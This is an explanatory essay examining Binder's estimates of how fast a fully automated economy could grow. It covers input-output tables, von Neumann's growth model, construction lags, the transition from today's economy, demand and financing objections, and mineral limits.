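Davidson and Hadshar's ratio of capital to value added covers manufacturers but leaves out the mines and power stations that supply them. Binder calculated how fast all of these industries could grow together, using two older tools from economics: a statistical table of what each industry buys from the others, and a mathematical model of an economy that reinvests everything it can.

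### Recipes for a whole economy

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s, although the International Input-Output Association credits François Quesnay with the basic idea almost two centuries earlier. Each row of a table shows what one industry sells to the others and to final buyers, and each column shows what one industry buys. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives the amount of each input it needs per unit. In *Structure of the World Economy* (1973), Leontief called these amounts "cooking recipes". In an example with invented figures, mining and other extraction used 0.34 units of other goods and 0.29 units of labour per unit of output.

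We can also use the recipes to calculate indirect needs. Leontief pointed out that the chemical industry uses coal both as a raw material and indirectly, through the electricity it consumes. The coal mine needs electricity too, so the power station must burn a little more coal to supply the mine, and so on. Each step adds less than the one before, so the total is finite. Supply and demand must also balance for every good, since the economy can't use more coal than it has.

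Such a recipe lists only what an industry uses up. A car plant uses up sheet steel but keeps its presses for years. To calculate growth, an economist also has to know how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out.

### Von Neumann's growth model

John von Neumann presented a model of a growing economy at Princeton in the winter of 1932, well before he turned to self-copying machines. In the English version, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), he described an economy in which "goods are produced from each other" and asked how fast total production could increase. He assumed that doubling all the inputs to a process doubles its output, that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that owners reinvest everything beyond the necessities that workers consume.

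Each process in the model turns one collection of goods into another over a fixed period. A new machine that goes into a process comes out slightly worn, and von Neumann counted the worn machine as a different good. Several processes can make the same good, and the solution determines which ones producers use.

Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a single maximum rate at which everything can grow in fixed proportions, and that the interest rate must then equal the growth rate. The maximum need not be positive, because an economy with poor enough methods would shrink. His proof assumed that every process uses or makes at least a little of every good, since otherwise the economy might split into unconnected parts. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes how Kemeny, Morgenstern and Thompson generalised the model in 1956.

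The assumption about labour was false for every economy in 1932, but it would be true under full automation, because robots and computers could be produced like any other goods. Trammell and Korinek found that, across growth models, growth rises dramatically if machines can replicate themselves, even if AI does no research. The assumption about natural resources would still be false, because companies mine the best ores first.

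### An example with two industries

Suppose one industry makes machines and another makes materials. Each machine contains 0.4 units of materials, and producing a unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials. For each unit of yearly output, the machine industry also needs 1 machine to work with, and the materials industry needs 1.5.

If the economy makes M machines and Q units of materials a year, the materials must balance:

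Q = 0.4 × M + 0.2 × Q, so Q = 0.5 × M

Materials output is therefore half of machine output. All the new machines go into expanding the two industries. If both grow at a rate g, then

M = g × (1.0 × M + 1.5 × Q) = g × 1.75 × M

Dividing by M gives 1 = g × 1.75, so g is 0.57 a year and the economy doubles in 1.2 years. If 10% of machines wear out each year, part of the output has to replace them, and the equation becomes 1 = (g + 0.1) × 1.75. Then g falls to 0.47 a year and doubling takes 1.5 years.

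The number 1.75 is an eigenvalue, meaning it scales one particular mix of goods without changing the proportions. To make one machine and half a unit of materials a year, the economy needs 1.75 machines. To build those machines in a year, it would have to produce 1.75 machines and 0.875 units of materials, the same mix 1.75 times as large. Without wear, the growth rate is 1 divided by 1.75.

The growth rate depends on how the economy divides its machines between making machines and making materials. Suppose that it has 175 machines and, for simplicity, that none wear out. If 100 of them make machines and 75 make materials, the economy produces 100 new machines a year, or 57% of the stock. If the owner moves 20 machines from materials to machine-making, the remaining 55 produce enough materials for only 73 new machines. Many of the machine-making machines then stand idle, and the growth rate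 falls to 42%.

The example is also consistent with von Neumann's result about interest. If a machine costs 1 and investors charge 57% a year for the use of machines, a unit of materials costs 1.07. Making a new machine then takes 0.43 worth of materials and 0.57 of interest, which add up to exactly 1. At any higher interest rate, making machines would lose money.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

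In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies the same reasoning to 398 American industries. For each good,

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

Binder sets consumer purchases and exports to zero, so all output that isn't used up in production or replacement becomes new capital. In matrix form, this is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of an industry's output, A gives the inputs used up, D gives the replacement needs, and B gives the capital required. The maximum growth rate is the value of g that solves this equation with a positive output of every good. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of positive numbers, guarantees that there is only one such value.

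The recipes come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and describe 2017, the latest year with detailed tables. Companion statistics give the value of each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder left out patents and software, which Davidson and Hadshar's capital figure includes, but added $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants that private companies depend on. This brought total capital to about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value each year and buildings 2 to 4%.

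If labour cost nothing, this economy could grow at 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. Binder then added two industries to replace the workers: one makes robot bodies and the other runs data centres. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock replaces about four employees who each cost $70,000 a year. Replacing each dollar of annual physical labour therefore takes about 10 cents' worth of robots.

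All labour, physical or not, also requires computing. Binder used a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a million billion calculations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do 30 times as many. It can also run all year, while people work about 2,000 hours, so one server could replace about 130 workers. With its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs $425,000, or about 5 cents for each dollar of labour it replaces in a year.

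Paying for robots and computing reduces the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56, for a doubling time of 1.2 years. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.33 and the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with these figures.

The tenfold case is worth taking seriously because robots in early 2026 typically worked three to ten times more slowly than people. A $30,000 robot that works at a tenth of human speed costs as much per unit of work as a $300,000 robot that works at human speed. Even a tenfold increase may be too small for computing, because the top of Carlsmith's plausible range is 10,000 times the bottom. However, the cost of running AI has been falling quickly.

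Nobody has statistics for a mass-production robot industry, so Binder averaged the input recipes for machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and assumed as much capital per dollar of output as a car plant. Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures suggest that the capital estimate is reasonable. At their density, a plant making $30,000 robots would earn about $2,700 a year per square foot, compared with about $3,300 for a car plant on Shulman's figures. But an average recipe can't show whether precision gearboxes would run short.

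### What the fastest-growing economy would produce

An economy growing at this rate would look very different from today's. Binder's figures below are percentages of total output at present prices, and those prices would change a great deal as the economy changed.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
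| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Machinery would make up 16 times as much of the economy as it does now. The calculated growth rate is for an economy that already has this composition, and shifting today's economy to that composition would take several years.

### Running the equipment for longer

Factories could also grow faster by using their equipment for more of the week. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce if they made full use of their existing shifts. It also asks how much they could produce in an emergency, with no limits on working hours but with realistic stops for maintenance. Binder used the answers to calculate growth rates for both cases, and added a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week.

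Higher utilisation reduces the capital needed per unit of output, but not the materials. In the two-industry example, using every machine 40% more would cut the capital requirement from 1.75 machines to 1.25. With 10% of machines wearing out each year, growth would rise from 0.47 to 0.70 per year.

The table shows how Binder's annual growth rate changes as each cost is added. The third row doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, to allow for poorer ores and a switch to cleaner energy. The last row follows from the one above it.

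| | Current use | Full use of existing shifts | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but machines would still need to cool down and cutting tools would still wear out. At today's working hours, the same economy would take a year and a half to double. The often-quoted doubling time of about a year therefore depends on running 2017 equipment for many more hours than its owners did.

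Machines might wear out sooner if they ran for more hours. Binder assumes that they lose the same value each year however much they run, which is realistic for a pipeline but not for a lathe. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would fall by about 0.025 a year in an emergency and 0.09 at 168 hours a week. Neither reduction would change the overall result much. Equipment also loses some of its value on paper because newer models come onto the market, which would not happen in an economy without new technology.

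A bigger problem is that the 168-hour column may overstate how much more mines and building sites could produce by running nonstop. The Census survey does not cover these industries, so Binder uses average working weeks of 46 hours for mining and 40 for construction. These come from employment statistics, which normally measure how long each employee works, not how long a site operates. A mine with three crews may already run its excavators for most of the week. If so, running them for all 168 hours would increase output by much less than the nearly fourfold rise that Binder's figure implies. The construction figure matters most because construction would be the largest industry in the fastest-growing economy, although building sites are less likely than mines to work at night.

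The emergency estimates are safer to rely on, but they still come from a survey of managers. A manager who says a plant could produce 40% more has usually not tried it, and certainly not while every supplier was also trying to produce more.

### How construction lags slow growth

To see how much construction lags matter, suppose that each unit of capital makes r units of new capital a year, but that a new unit starts work only after a lag. The amount of capital that comes into use now depends on how much was at work one lag ago:

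growth of capital now = r × capital one lag ago

If capital grows at a steady rate g, the stock one lag ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−g × lag). Dividing both sides by today's capital gives

g = r × exp(−g × lag)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given lag reduces growth more when the economy grows faster. The equation is easy to solve by trial and error. With r = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, a starting guess of 0.8 on the right gives 0.54. Putting 0.54 back in gives 0.61, and repeating this settles at about 0.59. The lag lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14.

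In Part 1, Binder solves the full set of industries in the same way, by repeated guessing. With half-year lags for both buildings and equipment, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.58. The simple formula gives 0.59, so it approximates the full calculation well.

The next table applies the formula to an economy with r = 0.8 and to one whose capital is twice as productive.

| Lag | Growth rate, r = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth rate, r = 1.6 | Doubling time |
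|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 | 5 months |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months | 1.19 | 7 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.98 | 8 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 | 15 months |

Doubling the productivity of capital doubles the growth rate if there is no lag, but raises it by only 44% if there is a two-year lag. In a very fast economy, building factories sooner would therefore matter more than making them more productive. Lags matter less at the slower rates in Part 1, but they still add several months to each doubling. Because their effect is larger when growth is faster, they reduce growth by about a fifth in the 168-hour column of the earlier table but by only an eighth at current use.

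Binder's final rates of 0.59 and 0.95 are based on average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Binder counts the average lag as half the construction time, so a six-month lag means a building takes about a year. Binder expects robot crews to build faster than that, so this part of the estimate is conservative.

In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaced the two lags with separate ones for each industry and added time for setting up and testing chip plants and other complex works after construction. This version assumes that AI removes all permit delays and that builders match the fastest projects on record, but it still allows time for concrete to set and furnace linings to cure. The extra detail made little difference to the growth rate, which was 0.68 at emergency utilisation, compared with 0.63 from the simpler method with similar lags.

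These lags exclude time spent on waiting lists. A customer may wait years for a large transformer, but most of that time passes before construction starts. Excluding the wait makes sense for an economy in which transformer factories grow as fast as everything else, but it would be too optimistic for the first few years, when orders would rise much faster than capacity.

### Results for other countries

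American industry might be unusually good at reproducing itself, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Leaving out Britain and Ireland, growth rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54, giving doubling times of about 12 to 21 months. The American rate was also 0.54 on this data, which divides each economy into only 45 industries. That is about 11% lower than the American rate with 398 industries, so more detailed tables would probably raise the other countries' rates too.

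This is reassuring about the choice of country, but it is weaker evidence for the method because the same assumptions apply to every country. The results do not include China, which makes most of the world's humanoid robots but is not in the OECD.

An engineer who commented on Part 3 had reached a similar figure without input-output tables, using what the engineer called a much cruder analysis. It estimated that a machine shop staffed by people could duplicate its own equipment in about a year. But a machine shop buys its metal and electricity from others, and on Binder's figures, machine-tool makers could replace their equipment in about four weeks. The two estimates therefore have similar totals but differ on the time needed for machine tools.

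### Fixed recipes

Input-output analysis normally assumes that producers never change their methods. Econlib's *Wassily Leontief* gives the standard objection that when an input becomes expensive, producers use less of it and more of something else. Predictions that take an input-output table literally will therefore be wrong. Still, Binder's essay reports that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. But that forecast covered five years in an economy that still employed people. Full automation would change the price of labour far more than anything that happened in those years.

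The ability to substitute can't lower the maximum growth rate, though, because producers who can choose between an old recipe and a new one can always keep the old one. Von Neumann's model allowed for such choices, while Part 1 gives each industry a single recipe, the average American one in 2017. Binder's rate is therefore lower than the maximum that von Neumann defined, and better methods would raise Binder's rate.

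This argument holds only while the same inputs keep producing the same output. A copper mine that has used up its best ore has to use poorer ore, and a factory on a remote site may need more roads and power lines than the average one. Binder also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that an economy 100 times larger would need 100 times as much of everything. Larger factories can be more efficient, so the growth estimate could be too high or too low.

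### Dollars in place of physical quantities

The growth rate depends on physical quantities. The official tables are in dollars, which isn't a problem in itself, because Leontief's balances work in any unit and a dollar's worth of steel at 2017 prices is a fixed amount of steel. In the two-industry example, counting materials in half-units would raise the materials needed per machine from 0.4 to 0.8 units and halve the machines needed per unit of materials, but the growth rate would still be 0.57.

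The difficulty is that every industry makes many different products. A dollar spent on machinery might buy part of a water pump or part of a grinding machine for gears, and the fast-growing economy would need many more grinding machines. The capital figures are even less detailed than the recipes. Official statistics give capital for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder has to assume that all the detailed industries within each one need the same capital per dollar of output. A gearbox maker gets the same figure as other machinery makers, though its precision equipment may cost more.

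Ireland shows how far dollar figures can mislead. Multinational companies report profits there from factories elsewhere, so the tables show a lot of output with very little capital. As a result, Ireland's calculated growth rate is 1.14, the highest of the 18 countries. Binder excludes Ireland for this reason, and Britain because of a fault in its capital data.

Binder also uses official capital figures that subtract depreciation, so a lathe that has lost half its value counts as half a lathe. If it still does the work of a new one, replacing its output would take twice as much capital as the figures record. Binder's growth rates are therefore too high to the extent that old American equipment works better than its book value implies. The size of this error is hard to judge because official depreciation rates include obsolescence as well as wear.

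### If people still had to do some of the work

All of Binder's rates assume full automation. The recipes include services that companies buy, such as legal advice and advertising, so Binder in effect assumes that AI provides those too. Machines would not have to replace doctors or babysitters, whose work is not an input to making steel.

In von Neumann's model, a single essential input with a fixed supply would stop growth, as happened with the imported parts in the lunar factory. Binder replies that a few tasks that still needed people would not limit growth for some time, because people who had lost other jobs could do them. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is 4.3 doublings, or about five years at a doubling time of 14 months. Binder expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then.

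The calculation requires almost everyone to move into the remaining work. That is plausible for packing boxes but not for repairing chip-making equipment, which takes years to learn. A twenty-fold increase in production is therefore an upper limit. If only a tenth of the workforce could do the remaining work after training, and a twentieth was already doing it, production could only double before a shortage of workers held it back.

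Vasco Grilo, who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on a discussion forum, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. That is a fair reading of Part 1, which assumes both full automation and full reinvestment.

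## The transition from today's economy

An economy able to double every year would not do so in its first year of full automation, because it would have too few factories that make machinery. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output, but it would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Much of America's capital is houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which serve consumers and can't produce more capital. A bakery's owner can spend its profits on a power station only if somebody has the capacity to build one.

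In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long it would take to change this mix, first with a short formula that ignores differences between industries and then with a model of 71 industries.

### A small automated sector in a large economy

Suppose investors set up a group of mines, power stations and factories that run without people. This automated sector reinvests everything it produces, so its capital, K, grows at a rate g. The ordinary economy produces Y a year and sends a share i of that to the automated sector as new machines and buildings:

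growth of K per year = g × K + i × Y

At first, nearly all the growth comes from the second term. If the sector starts with nothing, then after t years it has

K = (i × Y ÷ g) × (exp(g × t) − 1)

Binder treats the ordinary economy as constant, so total output has doubled when the automated sector also produces Y a year. If it needs v units of capital for each unit of yearly output, it reaches that point when K = v × Y. Solving for the time gives

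years to the first doubling = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × v ÷ i)

The table uses g = 0.6, which is close to Binder's rate for an economy without construction lags at today's working hours. It uses v = 3, the ratio of capital to output in the United States. Americans spend about 13% of GDP on buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder takes that share as a rough upper limit for i.

| Share of GDP sent to the automated sector | Years until total output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
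|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 14.3 |

Cutting investment in the automated sector by a factor of 130 makes the first doubling take less than three times as long. Halving the sector's share of investment delays it by only about 14 months, the time the sector takes to double once. The growth rate, g, matters more. If g were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the first doubling would take 6.9 years at the 13% share.

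Two of these inputs look too high, but the errors nearly cancel. Most of today's investment replaces worn-out capital, so the ordinary economy would shrink if all 13% went elsewhere. If only half of that were available, the first doubling would take 5.6 years. But a sector that grows by 0.6 a year must produce at least 0.6 units of output per unit of capital, so its v can't exceed 1.7. Today's ratio of 3 is higher because so much of today's capital is houses and offices. With both inputs corrected, the first doubling would take 4.7 years.

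### A plan for 71 industries

The formula assumes that investors can turn any investment spending into the machines they need. Binder's larger model drops this assumption. In it, a planner starts with American industry as it is and decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's plant to use and where to build more.

No industry can produce more than its plant allows. New plant has to come from what is left of each good after current production, replacements and consumption. People consume as much of each good as they do today. Net exports also stay the same, so the planner can't import more machine tools to make up for a shortage.

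The planner's choice of final product makes little difference to most of the transition, a result economists call the turnpike theorem. A driver on a long journey will go out of the way to reach a motorway, stay on it for most of the distance and leave it near the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 15 years should first expand machinery, metals and construction, let that mix of industries grow at its maximum rate, and build shoe factories only near the end. This plan would not suit someone who wanted shoes next year. Binder also requires the planner to finish with the fastest-growing mix, so the finding that the economy reaches that mix is partly an assumption.

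Machinery and metals output doubles within months, because these industries are small and the planner gives them priority. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity is the slowest of the industries that matter most for growth. It already makes up a large part of the economy, so there are fewer spare resources to redirect to it, and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities, which are mainly electricity suppliers, as a measure of the size of the whole economy.

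| | Free labour, current use of plant | Robots and computing at estimated cost, current use | Robots and computing at estimated cost, emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until power output doubles | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Years until it quadruples | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Years until it is eight times as large | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Doubling time at the maximum growth rate, in years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

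In the middle column, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix. The maximum rates are slightly lower than those in Part 1 because this model has fewer industries.

Paying for robots and computing adds only a few months, while running existing plant harder saves almost two years. It saves so much time because the planner is short of plant at the start and would otherwise have to build more. Some of the gain probably comes from existing power stations. In Binder's data, American utilities run at 73% of capacity, so full use would raise their output by 37% without any new stations. Many stations are idle at night because people use less electricity then, and factories that ran around the clock could use some of that spare capacity.

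The times in the table do not include construction delays. Binder assumes that buildings start producing half a year after builders commit the materials, and equipment after about five weeks. Including these delays lengthens the first doubling at emergency use from 2.4 years to about four. Binder gives a similar schedule in the article for general readers, where electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two.

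The model probably makes power stations too easy to build, because it treats all machinery as one industry. The planner can switch that industry's capacity from tractors to turbines without delay or cost. Real turbine makers have order backlogs of several years, and during the transition everyone would be ordering turbines at once. Binder leaves these backlogs out of the lags in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*.

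### Why more robots would not be enough

At emergency utilisation, the number of robots in Binder's model passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with Denain and Rivière's scenario for 2030, in which factories make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year after a jump in demand. The comparison mixes robots in service with robots made per year, but the figures still roughly agree when yearly production is added up. Factories would build about 5 million robots on the way to an output of 10 million a year, and another 14 million in the fourth year if output doubled again, for a total of about 19 million. With Denain and Rivière's safer figure of 1.5 million a year, the total would be less than 4 million, so Binder's path requires the optimistic end of their range.

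Twenty million robots at $30,000 each would cost $600 billion, less than 2% of the capital in Binder's tables. Binder's analysis differs from Shulman's argument about car plants mainly because it considers how quickly everything that robots work with could grow, rather than how quickly industry could make a very large number of robots. A converted car industry could deliver robots years before there were enough machine tools, smelters and power stations for them to use.

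Early robots would still be valuable because they could staff extra shifts. At Binder's figure of four employees per robot, 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people, more than enough to run American factories at night and at weekends. In the model, moving from current to emergency use brings the first doubling forward by almost two years. Car plants could therefore speed up the transition by making existing equipment more productive, but after that, additional robots would have to wait for new plant.

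### Reusing existing buildings and equipment

The American economy has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in industries that would shrink relative to the rest. Binder tested whether the planner could save time by scrapping some of it and using the components elsewhere. Even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of the value, electricity output doubled at most a few months sooner.

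Most existing capital is in use, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. The capital a fast-growing economy would need least is mostly housing, which contains little that would help build a steelworks.

Binder also let the planner postpone consumers' purchases of durable goods, such as cars, and found a negligible effect. This seems to contradict the American experience of 1942, when car makers stopped selling to civilians and switched to weapons. The effect is small because durable goods make up less than 2% of consumption in the model. That share looks low, since they account for about a tenth of American consumer spending, although that figure includes imports and retailers' margins. A larger share would make postponement more useful.

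The test also seems to count a reused building only as construction work saved. That leaves out the construction lag it avoids, which is the main advantage of converting an existing plant. Reuse might therefore help more than Binder found, especially in robot and machinery plants. It would do little for electricity, because hardly any existing buildings could become power stations.

### How much output people would have to reinvest

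On Binder's fastest path, consumption stays at today's level while investment rises from about 20% of output to more than 60% by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. Binder doesn't think any real economy would keep consumption flat for that long.

Letting consumption rise slows growth only modestly. In one version, consumption starts to grow after a year, and electricity output doubles in 3.2 years instead of 2.4. Consumption can't grow sooner because several industries currently sell their whole surplus to consumers and have to expand before they can supply more.

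In another version, Binder limits investment to a fixed share of GDP. The next table gives the results at emergency utilisation. Each cell shows how many years electricity output takes to double, then how many more it takes to double again.

| Largest share of GDP invested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than about 70% | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
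| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

Saving more than about 70% of GDP brings no benefit, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. With a half-year lag, cutting investment from 50% to 30% of GDP adds a year to the first doubling and almost a year to the second. Without a lag, the first doubling would still take less than six years if investment were 20% of GDP, close to the current American rate.

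Binder's summary figure of four to five years for the first doubling assumes high saving, fast construction and plant running at emergency levels. At today's working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with no construction lag and consumption held flat, so realistic lags and some extra consumption would make it considerably longer.

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much people would choose to save. It balances the benefit of faster growth against people's impatience and the declining value of extra consumption as they get richer:

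chosen growth rate = (maximum growth rate − impatience) ÷ η

Here η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, so patient people would reinvest between half and nearly all of their output. In Part 1, Binder uses this method to reduce the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, which gives a doubling time of 2.2 years.

Binder is right to put little trust in the result, because the estimates of η come from economies that grow by a few per cent a year. People who feared a war or a catastrophe might see little point in saving, while governments that feared each other might invest far more than their citizens would choose.

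### Who would buy the output

Binder's planner doesn't need customers, but a company in a market builds a factory only if it expects to sell what the factory makes, and people who have lost their jobs to machines can't buy much. In February 2026, the finance writer James Van Geelen, writing as Citrini, brought this objection to a wide audience with a recession scenario (Fortune, 2026). In the scenario, office workers lose their salaries to AI and stop spending, and the economy shrinks.

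In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas illustrates the argument with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines replace the workers in fishing alone, the workers move to the coconut groves, and everyone may be better off. If machines replace them in both jobs, the workers have no income, and total demand falls to the 200 items that the owners want, even though the machines could produce 10,000.

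Imas then gives a numerical example in which wages fall from 60% of income to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. As income moves from workers to owners, average spending from an extra dollar falls from 62 cents to 23.5. Lower prices increase the spending that doesn't depend on income, but only from 38 to 40, because people already have enough of most things. Total output is this basic spending divided by the share of an extra dollar that people don't spend:

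before: 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

after: 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) = 52

Output falls by almost half because, in this version, the money that owners save drops out of the economy. Imas also considers a version in which owners can invest their savings. Investment would then have to exceed half of output to keep output at 100, which Imas calls unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Without those projects, output falls to about 37.

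Binder's transition would require investment on that scale. It would also give owners the sort of project that Imas's example lacks, a robot that pays for itself within months. Heavy saving by owners causes a slump in Imas's model and very fast growth in Binder's because only in Binder's can the owners find something worth building.

Imas doesn't expect a collapse either, and said in a 2026 interview with Patel that output would shrink only if owners reached a limit on what they wanted to buy and their savings never became investment. Patel thought it would be crazy for people to have AI as capable as humans and not want more data centres to run it. Imas still expects weak demand to hold growth back, and suggests a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen.

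Investment demand answers the objection for the first few years, but the machines must eventually make something people want, not just more machines. Binder replies that people's needs are far from met. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. This shows that the goods would be useful, but not that the people who need them could pay for them. Poor countries would need income from capital, aid or something else to sell.

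Rivalry between countries doesn't depend on consumers. If two countries could both grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. A country with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would have four times its rival's output, and could use it to make weapons. Forethought's interview with Binder also covers the idea that competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth and stick to it. The argument is convincing for hostile states but weaker for companies, which compete for customers and cut investment when sales disappoint.

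Some people may also want to accumulate wealth for its own sake or to pay for huge projects. Philip Trammell, who joined Imas in the interview, pointed out that people who never feel they have enough capital will save more and end up owning most of it. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who could take far more money out of Meta to spend but leaves it there to fund data centres. A few such owners could keep investment high even if everybody else had all they wanted, and growth would then depend on what those owners chose to build.

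Saving could also be too low. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the economy's capital. As software gradually takes over their work, they earn and save less, and the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation with a low saving rate, national income first rises by 7.8% and later falls to 4.2% below its starting level, with 65% less capital. With a much higher saving rate, people end up better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments plenty of time to respond, and owners in Binder's economy would have large incomes to save from. Still, the simulation is a reason not to assume that automation always raises investment.

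### What the planner leaves out

Real investors would have to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and the higher prices would make restarting idle factories worthwhile. Companies might even hire more factory workers while the boom lasted, and those workers' wages would support demand.

Higher prices would also hurt people who had lost their jobs. The planner guarantees today's total consumption, but a market does not. Investors could buy steel and building work that would otherwise go into homes. The transition might then be faster than in Binder's model but leave poorer households with less.

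Somebody also has to finance the new plant before it earns anything. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when savings from non-wage income could cover all the investment that further automation needs. Until they do, automation depends partly on the savings of workers whose jobs it threatens. Binder's planner can direct output to investment from the first day, regardless of who owns that output.

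Financial markets might not fund the transition even if it would eventually succeed. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy that can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. Once there is a lot, owners receive more of the income and save much of it, which keeps interest rates low and helps sustain the capital. But investors who value companies correctly at the start won't pay for enough capital to get there, so the transition requires them to be too optimistic for a while. If they discover their mistake too soon, the transition fails, though the plant already built can remain. A crash in share prices could therefore delay growth without showing that the technology was useless.

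The planner in Binder's model also coordinates everyone's decisions, so a power company builds stations because the planner knows that factories will need them. In a market, a power company might wait for factories to be built while factory owners waited for electricity. Turbine makers might refuse to expand tenfold for a boom that could end before their new plants opened. Long-term contracts, government guarantees or a few very large companies could reduce this problem. Governments used such methods for wartime production.

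Competition can also make companies automate too much for their own good. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that sell to each other's workers. A company that replaces its staff keeps all the savings in wages, but its rivals bear most of the loss from reduced spending. With ten equal companies, it might bear only a tenth. Each company gains by replacing more people, even when all of them foresee the fall in demand. In this model, only a tax reduces automation to the level that is best for the companies as a group. The model's basic version assumes that owners spend nothing in the companies' market, so it leaves out the investment boom that Binder describes.

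Binder acknowledges that the model omits a slow start, when investors have not yet moved their money and builders are still learning to use robots. But the economy may have shifted towards machinery and data centres before full automation arrives. Davidson and Hadshar also describe an earlier stage in which AI guides human workers, and any extra machinery produced then would shorten the transition. A slow start would delay all the later doublings by about the same amount, without lengthening them.

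## Minerals, energy and chips as limits

Binder's growth rates already include an allowance for scarce resources. In Part 1, doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels lowers growth at emergency utilisation from 0.79 a year to 0.70. The allowance looks generous for minerals but too small for energy if the economy has to run on solar power.

A shortage of even a cheap input can hold up production. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. But when China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, some car makers had to cut or temporarily stop production. So we need to know how much of an input exists and how quickly producers could supply more, as well as how much its price would rise.

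### Ore grades and the mineralogical barrier

Ore grade is the share of metal in mined rock. Copper ore now averages about 0.5% copper, so producing a tonne of metal requires digging and crushing about 200 tonnes of ore. If the grade halves, miners have to process twice as much rock, which takes roughly twice the equipment and energy. Smelting costs hardly change, because mills first concentrate the ore to about 30% copper, whatever its original grade. *Ore grade, metal production, and energy* (1975), a US Geological Survey publication, argues that the growing need for equipment and energy sets a lower limit on the grades worth mining for everyday purposes.

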